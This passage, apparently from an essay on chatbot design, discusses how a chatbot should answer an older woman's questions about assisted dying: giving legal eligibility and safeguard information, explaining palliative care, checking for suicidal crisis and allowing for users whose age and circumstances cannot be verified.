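The chatbot should therefore tell her who qualifies for an assisted death where she lives, which safeguards apply and how to raise the subject with her doctor. It should also explain what palliative care could do for her, since she may not know that her symptoms are treatable. It should not recommend an assisted death, praise it as brave or dignified, or try to talk her out of asking. It can still withhold method information, because doctors handle the lawful process and she doesn't need those details from a chatbot.

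The chatbot should also ask how she is coping. If she says that she is thinking of ending her life outside the legal process, she needs the same response as anyone else at risk, because being eligible for an assisted death doesn't protect her from a suicidal crisis. If she says she is asking only because she doesn't want to be a burden on her daughter, the chatbot can ask whether her daughter has ever said she is one, and suggest that she and her daughter talk with her doctor.

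The chatbot can't confirm her age, her diagnosis or where she lives, so its answer also has to be safe for a healthy man of 25 who tells the same story. Where the law covers only terminal illness, an accurate account of the conditions offers him nothing he could use, and the question about how he is coping may let him say what is really wrong. The answer is harder to get right in the few countries whose laws extend to people who are not dying, because the conditions alone may not distinguish a settled request from a crisis, and a chatbot can't judge which one it is reading. It should keep asking about immediate danger, explain that only doctors who have examined the person can assess a request, and help the person get an appointment.
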